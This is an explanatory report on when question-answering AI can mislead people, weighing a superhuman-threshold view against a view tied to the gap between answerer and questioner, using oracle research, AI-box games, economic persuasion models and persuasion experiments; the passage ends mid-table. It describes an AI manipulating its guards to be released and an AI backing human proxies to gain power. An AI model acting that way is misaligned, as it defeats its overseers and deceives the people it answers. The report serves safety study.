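# Manipulation by AI answerers: the gap with the questioner versus superhuman ability

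## Two claims about when an answering AI can mislead

Manipulation by question-answering AI is a topic in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how people can prevent it. A system that only answers questions cannot move money or open a door, but it can still cause harm if the person asking believes a misleading reply and acts on it. The answerer is the AI system that replies, whether a chatbot in use today or a hypothetical machine, and the questioner is the person who asks.

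Writers disagree about when AI answerers become dangerously able to mislead people. Early work mostly held that the danger starts at superhuman intelligence, a view this report calls the threshold claim. The relative claim holds that the danger depends on the gap between the answerer and the particular person asking. Under the threshold claim, protection can wait until AI is superhuman, whereas the relative claim implies that some people need protection years before others do, and many may need it already.

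### Answers as a channel of influence

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Safety researchers took up the idea as a precaution: seal the machine off, leave one channel for text, and nobody has to solve the harder problem of giving it good goals first. (The word also has a humbler use. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, apply it to software that handles a single domain, such as a program for symbolic mathematics.)

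An AI that can only answer questions can still act on the world through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows this with a toy model in which an oracle answers a human's question by picking one output from the list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Most outputs simply end the exchange. Output e eventually leads someone to release the oracle, which brings the highest reward available, so an oracle that maximises reward picks e. The model's only psychological assumption is that some string of words would have this effect, and it has no term for who reads the answer.

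Their remedies don't take the reader into account either. A "counterfactual" oracle is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores it against what actually happens, so it gains nothing by swaying a reader. A "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a short list of answers, sometimes just yes or no. Even then, two replies that are harmless separately can combine into a harmful message.

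An answer can also change the outcome it predicts without any lying or scheming. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6.

### The threshold claim

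The strict version of the threshold claim is that serious manipulation risk begins only when the answerer is superhuman. On this view, careful people can see through or refuse manipulation by a less capable answerer, but nobody can reliably do so with a superhuman one.

The classical setting comes from *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A superintelligent oracle is locked up and its builders talk to it by text. The threat is social engineering, in which the oracle talks people into things they should refuse. A companion piece from the institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compares the oracle to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Such a committee could guess each guard's weaknesses, play on rivalries within the institution,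 and offer an altruist a world without disease. "We are all vulnerable," the Oxford group concluded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had also tied the danger to superhuman ability in 2002. In his imagined dialogue, a sealed box might hold a "dumber-than-human AI", but a transhuman one would talk its way out.

Sarma and Hay note that the problems in the 2012 paper presume a superintelligent system. Armstrong and O'Rourke openly make the same assumption, on the grounds that nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easy people are to manipulate, and that a solution for the hardest case also covers the easy ones. That is a sensible way to choose a research problem, but it is not evidence that weaker systems are harmless. In the same passage, they remark that "very weak manipulative Oracles exist today", giving the example of news aggregators that feed readers stories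 matching their existing views. The strict claim, with its "only", therefore goes further than these writers did, though their choice of problem leaves an impression close to it.

The choice did steer attention, though. Sarma and Hay considered the question-answering systems in use at the time, including IBM's Watson and the information boxes in search engines, but set them aside as poor models of an oracle because the underlying technology varied so much and seemed unlikely to last. They mentioned bias and privacy in such systems only in a footnote.

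There is still a good argument for a threshold. People have always lived with clever liars, and have developed defences such as second opinions, cooling-off periods and suspicion. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* opens with a version of this point from a friend of its author, that humans, unlike software, adapt to a new exploit and push back. If those defences are suited to the human range of cunning, an answerer within that range would meet resistance everywhere, while one well outside it might meet none.

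### The AI-box games

The best-known evidence for the threshold claim comes from a game. Yudkowsky kept meeting people who proposed to keep an AI in a box and could not imagine anything it could say that would make them let it out. So he offered to play the AI himself, by text chat, for at least two hours, against a gatekeeper who had sole power to let him out and would earn money by refusing. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, both let him out.

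Yudkowsky later wrote fuller rules, and says he had followed those for the AI player in both games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, played after people had begun offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped. The usual summary, which the Oxford group repeats, is three successes in five games.

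This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls it "strictly anecdotal". Even if all five games had been run identically, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. Yudkowsky played the AI every time and chose his opponents. The first ones favoured boxing and said they could not imagine losing, while the later ones seemed to him merely curious, so nobody can tell whether the higher stakes or the different players explain his losses. Both sides also swore secrecy. His reason was that readers of a transcript would claim that they would have held out. They probably would, but the secrecy also means that no outsider knows what worked on the gatekeepers. He has hinted only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

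Both sides have won in other people's AI box games. The gatekeeper lost in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

The rules are the more interesting problem, because they remove almost every means of checking what the AI player says and leave the gatekeeper to rely on willpower. If the AI player says "here is a cure for cancer", the players must treat the cure as real, and the AI player supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. The gatekeeper cannot call a friend or take a week to think, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed. A commenter on the frustrating game pointed out that a real guard would wait a night before deciding and ask other smart people.

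Taken at face value, the wins also fit poorly with the claim they are meant to support, because the persuader had only human intelligence. The Oxford group reasons, fairly, that a real oracle would be better at persuasion. But if three gatekeepers gave way to a man typing messages, superhuman ability was not necessary.

### The relative claim

The relative claim can be just as precise. For a given questioner and question, the risk of being misled rises with how far the answerer exceeds that person in what matters for spotting a misleading answer, including knowledge of the topic, skill at argument, and the time and means to check. The claim doesn't specify a fixed level of machine ability. The same chatbot could be harmless to a cardiologist who asks about hearts but quite able to mislead her about tax law. Formal models of advice between a better-informed party and a worse-informed one give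 the idea a mathematical basis.

Let *a* be the answerer's level on some topic, *q* the questioner's, and *h* the level of the best-prepared humans. Treating each ability as a single number is a simplification, but it does no harm here. The threshold claim is that risk is low until *a* passes *h*, while the relative claim is that risk grows with *a* − *q*. The two claims agree if the questioner is the best-prepared human alive, because *q* then equals *h* and the answerer pulls ahead of the questioner only when it becomes superhuman. The threshold claim is therefore the relative claim applied to an expert questioner.

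The gatekeeper in the oracle literature is in an unusual position. This person knows that the machine may be hostile and only has to refuse one identifiable request. Yudkowsky's rules assume a gatekeeper who is intimately familiar with the AI project. The Oxford group would also have the guards ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then check, say, a thousand answers picked at random after the oracle has given them. The ordinary user of a public chatbot asks because she does not know the answer. She expects help, she is usually alone, and nothing distinguishes a bad answer from the good ones. If she asks about a rash or a loan, she may not have the means to check the answer, and nobody else reviews the exchange.

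The classical writers recognized this. Yudkowsky concedes in his rules that, where security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone". He excluded the janitor because the game was about people who felt sure of themselves. A defender of the threshold claim can also fairly point out that the stakes differ, since one gatekeeper's mistake could be a catastrophe, while one user's mistake is usually a bad decision. Much of the disagreement is about whether a large number of bad decisions counts as "serious".

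The relative claim also has weak points. Patients know less than their doctors and are mostly not harmed by it, so a knowledge gap makes it possible to mislead someone but does not by itself cause it. Some influence may not need much of a gap. A news aggregator cannot argue, and it influences readers by showing them stories that match their views. Its one advantage is a small gap, since it draws on stories the reader never sees. If flattery works as well on knowledgeable people as on ignorant ones, the relative claim is much weaker.

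### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Both claims concern manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, which is any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which removes options by force, and nudging, which rearranges the options on offer, are not manipulation. "Misleading" is a looser term than any of these, because a confident mistake also misleads, even when it is unintentional.

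An answerer's ability to mislead is also distinct from its tendency to try. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a covert goal. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in some chats, and in others gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that were also slanted towards one side. The team measured tendency by counting the model's manipulative tactics, and success by how far people's beliefs and choices shifted compared with the control group. Tendency did not consistently predict success, so a model that manipulates often may have little effect, and a low count of tactics does not guarantee that people are safe.

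They acknowledge that their measure of success is limited because it counts any change of mind, whether or not the model earned it fairly. They also describe manipulation as "dyadic", meaning that it involves two parties, because an attempt succeeds only if an actual person's view changes. No test of the model alone can therefore settle whether it can manipulate. This fits the relative claim well, but it does not show that differences in knowledge or time to check explain why some people are persuaded and others are not.

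### Three meanings of "superhuman"

The threshold claim depends on what "superhuman" means, and people use the word for very different achievements.

In its modest sense, superhuman persuasion means persuading better than an average person, so an answerer meets the standard by out-persuading randomly chosen members of the public. Expert-surpassing persuasion is harder because it requires persuading better than skilled humans do under the same conditions, with the same issues and the same kind of listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with 132 ordinary crowd workers and 56 elite debaters, and reports that AI beat both groups. It beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points of persuasive effect, measured as the average shift in agreement on a 0–100 scale against a control group. Super-persuasion is a third, hypothetical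 ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything.

The classical oracle has to be a super-persuader, or close to it, because it must persuade a guard who has resolved to refuse. Beating debaters by a few points falls far short of that. Headlines blur the difference. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, used the heading "Superpersuasion" for an issue covering the Hackenburg result (Import AI, 2026) and for another issue a year earlier (Import AI, 2025).

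Some forum writers think the extreme ability is irrelevant. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to the friend's optimism by noting that some human leaders have talked their way to power, so an AI could pick human proxies and help them do the same. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* guesses that a large company could train a system able to persuade a substantial fraction of people for less than $100 in computing. Neither writer offers supporting data.

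If "superhuman" means better than the average person, AI has already passed the threshold, and the two claims now differ mainly on who is safe from being misled. If it means super-persuasion, the threshold claim is a forecast about a machine that nobody has shown to exist. Persuading people is also different from misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted their AI to win by supplying information, and an answerer could beat every human debater with accurate facts.

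### What each claim predicts

Two kinds of experiment can tell the claims apart. One looks for listener traits, such as prior knowledge, that change the size of an effect (moderators). The other asks a judge, either a person or a weaker model, to decide whether a stronger system's answer is right, and varies how much stronger the system is than the judge.

| | Threshold claim | Relative claim |
|---|---|---|
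| First people at risk | Nobody, until the answerer passes the best humans; then nearly everyone, guards included | Those who know least about the topic and have the fewest means of checking |
| Protection from expertise | Ample below the threshold, almost none above it | Real, but only within the expert's own field, and weaker as the gap widens |
| Onset | Sudden, at about the same time for everyone | Gradual, at a different time for each person and topic |
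| Effect of a stronger model | Little until it crosses the line, then a great deal | New groups come within reach, and the gap widens for those already at risk |

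## Why a difference in knowledge or skill lets one party mislead another

A false answer, whether given by mistake or on purpose, does harm only if the questioner believes it and acts on it. This can happen when she can't tell from what she already knows that the answer is false, and checking it would take more effort than she is willing to make.

Whether a questioner checks an answer depends on the cost of checking, the loss she would suffer by acting on a false answer, and how likely she thinks it is that the answer is false. If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when it costs less than the loss multiplied by that probability. Suppose a wrong answer about a loan would cost her $500, and she thinks one answer in fifty is wrong. A check is then worth at most $10 to her, and an hour with a financial adviser costs far more, so she skips it. If she thought one answer in five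 was wrong, the check would be worth up to $100 and she might book the hour. An accountant with the same question would spot the error while reading, so she wouldn't need to pay for a check.

The gap between answerer and questioner mostly affects *c*, since the less the questioner knows, the harder an answer is to check. Her trust in the answerer affects *p*, which she has to guess. A sensible person can therefore act on a false answer, and the calculation is the same whether or not the answerer is cleverer than the best humans.

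### Whether spotting a trick is as hard as inventing it

A common argument on AI safety forums is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. An attacker might draft a hundred messages, predict how each would move the target, and send the most effective. A defender who predicts equally well will foresee that message's effect and can block it or attach a warning, but a less able defender will take it for an ordinary message. If this is right, vulnerability to manipulation depends almost entirely on the gap between the two parties, because a defender needs only to match the attacker's ability to be protected, whatever their absolute levels, and is exposed if he falls short at all.

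Even a defender as able as the attacker sees only the message that arrived, not the ninety-nine that the attacker threw away. A message that pushes towards a conclusion may be honest, because the conclusion may be correct, so he may need to watch for a while before he notices that the errors all favour the same side.

The argument also overstates the danger when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet an outsider can soon tell whether it works. A questioner can give problems like these to a far more capable answerer with little risk of harm.

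Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* uses this example and argues that people overrate checking because the problems that come to mind were selected for being easy to check. A commenter adds another example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but a person who sees only the product must factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is very hard.

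In the comments, one reader disagrees, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The reader adds that someone who receives a hopelessly tangled program can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The author replies that reviewing feels easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried the death penalty. The reader responds that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either.

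They come closest to agreeing about software. Both accept that it is harder to show that a program has no security holes than to write a secure one, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the checker has to search everywhere. The commenter argued that a flaw is usually quick to confirm once somebody points it out. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes a method based on this, in which one AI model writes the code, another points out possible bugs, and a person judges each one. The second model lowers *c* in the sum above. The author replied that juries hear opposing lawyers attack each other's case and still get verdicts wrong, although another commenter doubted that this was why juries fail.

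A questioner who reads "the third sentence is wrong, and here is the page that contradicts it" can check that claim in a minute. But she usually wants to know that nothing in the answer is misleading, and she has no quick way to check that. Sending the answer back doesn't help much either, because she must first realise that she can't judge it, and a wrong paragraph about a rash reads much like a right one. So the forum argument fails as a general law, but it nearly holds for the questions people ask precisely because they can't check the answer.

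### How to sway a judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

Economists have worked out how one party can influence another when both are perfectly rational. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report whatever he finds.

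With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with a cruder investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty. At 50% she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

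The judge has not been fooled in the sense that her beliefs are correct after either result. She puts the chance of guilt at 50% after an incriminating result and at zero after a clean one. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the figure she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit on the prosecutor, who can produce any spread of beliefs as long as the average stays at 30%. Her verdicts are also no worse than they were with no evidence, since she is still right 70 times in 100. But the mistakes have changed from 30 guilty people going free to 30 innocent people going to prison. The prosecutor has deprived her of the full investigation, which would have let her get all 100 right.

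The prosecutor's advantage over the judge is that he decides what evidence is produced, not that he knows more about any defendant. An AI answerer has a similar advantage when it chooses which considerations to bring up, but with the large difference that nothing forces it to report what it leaves out. An economist who proposed this comparison in a LessWrong post, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, cautions that the model requires a list of all possible states of the world, and expects making one to be practically impossible in most cases.

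### When the adviser can say anything

The prosecutor cannot lie, but in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender may send any message. Economists call this cheap talk because the message itself changes nobody's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) works through a numerical version in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

Suppose a mechanic knows how serious a car's fault is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and the customer does not. The customer wants a repair that matches the fault exactly, while the mechanic wants one that is larger by a fixed amount *b*, his bias. If the customer believed every report, the mechanic would exaggerate. Wolitzky shows this with faults that can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and a bias of 3/16. When the fault is 0, the mechanic wants a repair of 3/16. An honest report would lead to a repair 3/16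 smaller than he wants, while a claim of 1/4 would lead to one only 1/16 larger, so he claims 1/4. The customer knows this and stops believing exact figures.

Vague statements survive. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender ends up reporting only which of several ranges the truth falls in, as if the mechanic could say just "minor", "moderate" or "serious". In Wolitzky's version each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*; otherwise a mechanic whose case lies near a boundary would gain by shifting to the higher word. The low ranges are therefore the most exact, which fits the ordinary experience that a mechanic who says the fault is minor is easier to believe. Working the rule through gives the most informative result possible at each level of bias:

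| Mechanic's bias (*b*) | Messages that mean anything | Boundaries between them | Customer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 2/15 and 7/15 | 0.13 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 3/10 | 0.18 |
| 1/4 or more | 1, so he conveys nothing | none | 0.29 |

The further the mechanic's and customer's interests diverge, the less information the mechanic's messages carry. The customer still isn't fooled on average, because when she hears "serious" she allows for the whole range of problems the word could cover and picks a repair in the middle. But she is badly informed, and the mechanic is worse off too, since in this version both would prefer more informative messages.

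However, the two parties' interests rarely diverge on everything. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the customer learns nothing when he says "you should buy something". But he doesn't care which good she buys, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. If he reports that honestly, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and both are better off. A second adviser also helps if both advisers know the truth and the customer can respond to any disagreement between them with a choice that both dislike, because each then has reason to be honest.

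Crawford and Sobel find that talk becomes more informative as preferences grow more similar, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer preferences can sometimes reduce what the sender reveals. Intelligence is not a variable in either model. The mechanic has influence because he knows something the customer doesn't, and the prosecutor because he controls the evidence. Both want something their listener doesn't want. Under those conditions, a mechanic can influence a customer who is far more intelligent than he is.

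### Misplaced trust

If a rational listener who understands the sender is not fooled on average, then misleading a listener also requires trust that the sender doesn't deserve. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor has rigged the investigation to incriminate everybody, but the judge thinks it incriminates only one innocent person in ten, as an honest investigation might. The judge would then conclude from an incriminating result that the defendant is 81% likely to be guilty, because 30 of every 37 people incriminated by such an honest investigation would be.

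| What the judge gets | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 70 |
| An investigation that always finds the truth | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best investigation, which she understands | 60 | 70 |
| A rigged investigation, which she trusts | 100 | 30 |

Now her average belief in guilt is 81%, when the true figure is 30%. She reasons as well as before, and only her knowledge of where the evidence came from has changed.

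Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, add credulous listeners to the cheap-talk model. When some listeners may take statements at face value, speakers exaggerate, and the naive listeners are deceived into choices biased toward what the speaker wants. Yet speakers convey more information than in the model where everyone is strategic. Credulity therefore has some benefit, and people who believed no statements would learn nothing from them. Listeners can also be misled without being lied to. In a separate set of economic models, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work published in 1981, speakers can withhold facts but cannot make false statements, and a listener who assumes she has heard everything can still reach the wrong conclusion.

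The less informed party is at risk when the other party's interests differ from theirs and they don't know it. Patients mostly do well by trusting better-informed doctors because their interests are close, but they would do badly if those interests diverged without their knowing. To judge this risk with an AI answerer, the questioner would need to know whose purposes shaped its answers and how strongly, which even an expert in the subject may not know.

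### A toy model of the gap

A simple formula shows how the risk spreads across a population. Give the answerer a rating *A* for its ability to mislead on some topic, and each listener a rating *U* for his or her defences on that topic. Let the chance that an attempt to mislead succeeds be

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((U − A)/400))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, which turns the difference between two chess ratings into an expected score. Suppose that listeners' defences average 1600 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, so about two thirds of people fall between 1400 and 1800. These numbers are illustrative, and only the shape of the result matters. The rule that evenly matched parties split the outcomes equally is part of how the scale is defined rather than a finding. Nobody has measured people's defences this way, though experiments with weaker judges have produced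 some measured rating gaps between models.

| | A = 1500 | A = 1800 | A = 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of listeners rated below the answerer | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Chance of misleading a weakly defended listener (U = 1400) | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| Chance of misleading an average listener (U = 1600) | 36% | 76% | 97% |
| Chance of misleading a well-defended listener (U = 2000) | 5% | 24% | 76% |
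| Average chance over all listeners | 39% | 71% | 95% |

No single point on this curve marks the start of the danger. If danger begins for a person when the chance reaches 10%, the weakly defended listener is in danger once the answerer's rating is about 1020, and the well-defended one once it is about 1620. Moving the cut-off to 1% or 50% shifts both figures but leaves them 600 points apart, because the two listeners differ by 600 points. Someone who studied only well-defended listeners would correctly conclude that answerers rated below 1600 were fairly safe for that group, but the conclusion would not hold for weakly defended listeners.

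The threshold claim implies a different curve, which stays near zero for everybody until the answerer passes the best humans and then rises steeply. This curve results from giving every listener the same *U*, say 2200, which only about one person in 740 exceeds in this population, and replacing the 400 with 40. The chance is then 0.3% at a rating of 2100, 50% at 2200 and 99.7% at 2300.

The threshold claim needs both changes. If everyone has the same defence but the 400 stays, the answerer's chance of misleading someone takes about 760 points to climb from 10% to 90%. If the curve is steep but people differ as before, the average chance takes more than 500 points to make the same climb, because the answerer overtakes people one after another. So a defender of the claim has to explain both why a small advantage would suddenly be decisive and why a night janitor would be as hard to mislead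 as a professor. The second isn't absurd, because if the janitor can call the professor or use a tool that contains her knowledge, his defence on that question is close to hers.

The model's worst simplification is that it rates each party with a single number. Knowledge, skill at argument and time to check don't rise together, and a listener also needs some idea of who profits from the answer. If a cardiologist rates 2000 on hearts and 1400 on tax, an answerer rated 1800 on both would mislead her 24% of the time on hearts and 91% of the time on tax. A professor with two minutes to check an answer may be easier to mislead than a student with an afternoon.

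Part of the answerer's advantage is what it knows about the listener. In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor designs his investigation for a judge who starts from a 30% chance of guilt, but she privately starts from 20%. An incriminating result then raises her estimate only to 37%, so she acquits everybody. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a later extension of the model, the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's starting belief and has only the court's 40% conviction rate to work from. An answerer that has talked with someone for months would have much better information about that person.

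### The best case for a threshold

The threshold claim is most plausible when the target is a guarded expert. In the courtroom model, the prosecutor can get a conviction rate equal to the judge's starting belief in guilt, here 30%, divided by the certainty she demands. If she convicts at 50%, he gets 60 convictions in 100. If she demands 90%, he gets 33, and only about three of those convicted are innocent. Robertson studied a judge for whom a wrongful conviction weighs more than a just verdict. He found that the prosecutor gains something from persuasion even when she is extremely averse to such losses, but only if he does not underestimate her caution. If he designs the evidence for a judge who needs 50% and she needs 90%, he gets no convictions at all. A clumsy persuader therefore gets nothing from a wary person, and even a good one gets very little. The classical oracle's guard is wary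 in this way, and it is reasonable to think that only an extraordinary persuader would get far with him.

People also adapt. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of weak points in the argument that AI threatens human survival, sketches a world in which "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses" and little changes in court because AI prosecutors and AI defence lawyers are both brilliant. She adds that human ability can keep rising because people have AI tools themselves. If listeners' defences rise along with the answerer's skill, the gap stays small until some machine improves faster than anybody can respond. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect superhuman persuasion to come late. Persuasion, unlike skill at mathematics, has long mattered to human reproduction, so people should already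 be good at it, and machines should surpass them at it long after they do so in mathematics. The commenter doubts this argument, however, because language models already seem somewhat persuasive.

Grace also gives what may be the best argument for a real discontinuity, in a footnote about something else. Suppose that several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole cannot solve a 10 either, so the first machine that can is only slightly better than the best human and yet better than all of humanity. The same reasoning applies to misleading arguments. As long as somebody can see through the trick, a questioner can in principle find that person. Once nobody can, second opinions and expert committees stop working for everyone at about the same time. People might well confirm a solution that they could never have found,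 however, so the argument applies only to tricks that nobody can recognise even after someone points them out. Such tricks are most likely in ethics and other philosophy, where there is no agreed test for a correct answer.

A jump in ability could also cause a sudden rise in the chance of being misled, even if that chance increases smoothly with ability. If answerers went directly from 1500 to 2200 in the toy model, the average chance would rise from 39% to 95%. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the website of the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how such a jump might happen. Developers may be holding back from building powerful persuasion systems because doing so is unethical and risky, which leaves unused potential that he calls an "overhang". When the cost and risk fall far enough, one developer goes ahead and richer imitators follow.

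The argument about guarded experts is sound, but it covers few people, and somebody asking a chatbot about a rash is not on guard. Adaptation protects people once it reaches them, but even on Grace's picture better ads come before better immune responses, and people who see the ads in between have no protection. Adaptation also depends on victims noticing what happened, which is easier with a fraudulent invoice than with a slanted explanation. The argument from unsolvable problems identifies a real threshold, the point where the best-protected people lose their last protection, but it leaves open how much harm others suffer before then, and the leap in the toy model starts from 39% rather than zero.

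### Gradual tools and slight superiority

Kokotajlo takes a position between the claims. In an essay published two years before ChatGPT, he describes an overhang scenario but does not expect it to happen. He thinks persuasion tools will probably improve slowly, defences will improve too, and the result will be a modest decline in how well societies reason together. He labels the whole essay speculation.

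Most of his tools extend things that already existed in 2020. Analysers test which propaganda works on which audience. Feeders choose what people read. Chatbots might attract millions of users by being engaging, and their owners could later retrain them to push an ideology. A coach would read a conversation and advise the human persuader on what to say next, so it would not need to be good at conversation itself. None of these tools has to match human intelligence in general, so he thinks they could become powerful well before a machine that does.

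In his account, AI systems have an advantage because they have more data. Some strategies work only after a great deal of trial and error on similar people. No human persuader has time for that, but a system with access to millions of conversations does. Such a system also learns faster than past propagandists, who relied on slow and noisy signals, so it might outpace the public's growing wariness. This matters for the adaptation argument because the outcome depends on which side learns faster.

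Kokotajlo argues that small improvements matter, giving the example of a tool that makes an idea 10% better at spreading. If the idea passes on 10% more copies at every round, it is about 2.6 times as common after ten rounds as it would have been otherwise. He thinks it unlikely that the true side will win more often if every side has such tools, because two decades of the internet don't seem to have had that effect. He allows that well-designed rules of debate might achieve it in some fields. His view of the internet's effect is an impression, and the essay has no experiments to support it.

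*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives a more alarming account, because leaders such as Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained power without superhuman persuasion. One could object that these men were lucky and that many ambitious people failed for each of them, but the paper argues that an AI could back many human proxies at once and put more effort into those making progress. If each proxy had a 1% chance, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time. But the attempts would hardly be independent, since exposing one would put people on guard against the rest, and nobody knows whether each proxy's chance is 1% or 0.001%.

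The post's author thinks an AI would not need to persuade a crowd at first, because the heads of AI companies are the obvious targets. They control systems with close to a billion users, and the author argues that they are easier to persuade than most people, since they got where they are partly by expecting AI to turn out well and would like to believe this of a system they built. These people know more about AI than almost anyone. If the author is right about them, knowledge of the subject protects people less than the relative claim suggests, and wanting an answer to be true also makes a listener easier to mislead.

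Some commenters doubt that words alone can do so much. One notes that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games on his followers, and that the debates and legal arguments where language models do well take a different skill. Another describes a likeable but not especially clever AI that several talented people trust. It could bring them together to work on its behalf, as many human leaders do, without having to win an argument.

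## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

How AI compares with the best human persuaders matters a great deal to the threshold claim. Researchers have now compared them on a large scale in typed conversation, and the AI was more persuasive. Most of the experiments count any change of mind, whether the persuasion was fair or not, so they are only indirect evidence of how easily an AI could mislead people.

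### From a tie to a lead

Early comparisons found AI as persuasive as humans or less so. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found AI systems no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 debating machine that did worse than professional debaters. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared political messages GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a US party with messages by human persuasion experts, using 4,955 participants. GPT-4 roughly matched the experts overall and beat them on some issues.

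That test used written messages, and live conversation suits AI better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that chatting with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. In a chat, the persuader can answer objections and keep adding reasons, and an AI does both much faster than a person can type. So some of AI's progress since the GPT-4 tie may come from the change of format rather than better models.

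A small experiment at the University of British Columbia suggested the same explanation. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that 33 people pretended to be considering a vegan diet, an electric car or graduate school, and chatted with either GPT-4 or a human persuader. The participants found the AI more persuasive on all three topics. It made more arguments and wrote more, while the humans were better at asking questions. The result is weak evidence on its own because the sample was small and the participants were playing a part.

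### Five kinds of human persuader

The strongest evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants each rated one of ten stances on British policy on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with a persuader (for a median of 14 minutes), and rated the stance again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading models from four companies, instructed to persuade by giving information.

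The human persuaders included more than the usual crowd workers. The researchers recruited a sample of ordinary workers from the survey platform Prolific. They also held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed to change people's minds, and invited back roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten stances by voting for those they expected to argue best, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000, except among the ordinary crowd workers, who could win £10.

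| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
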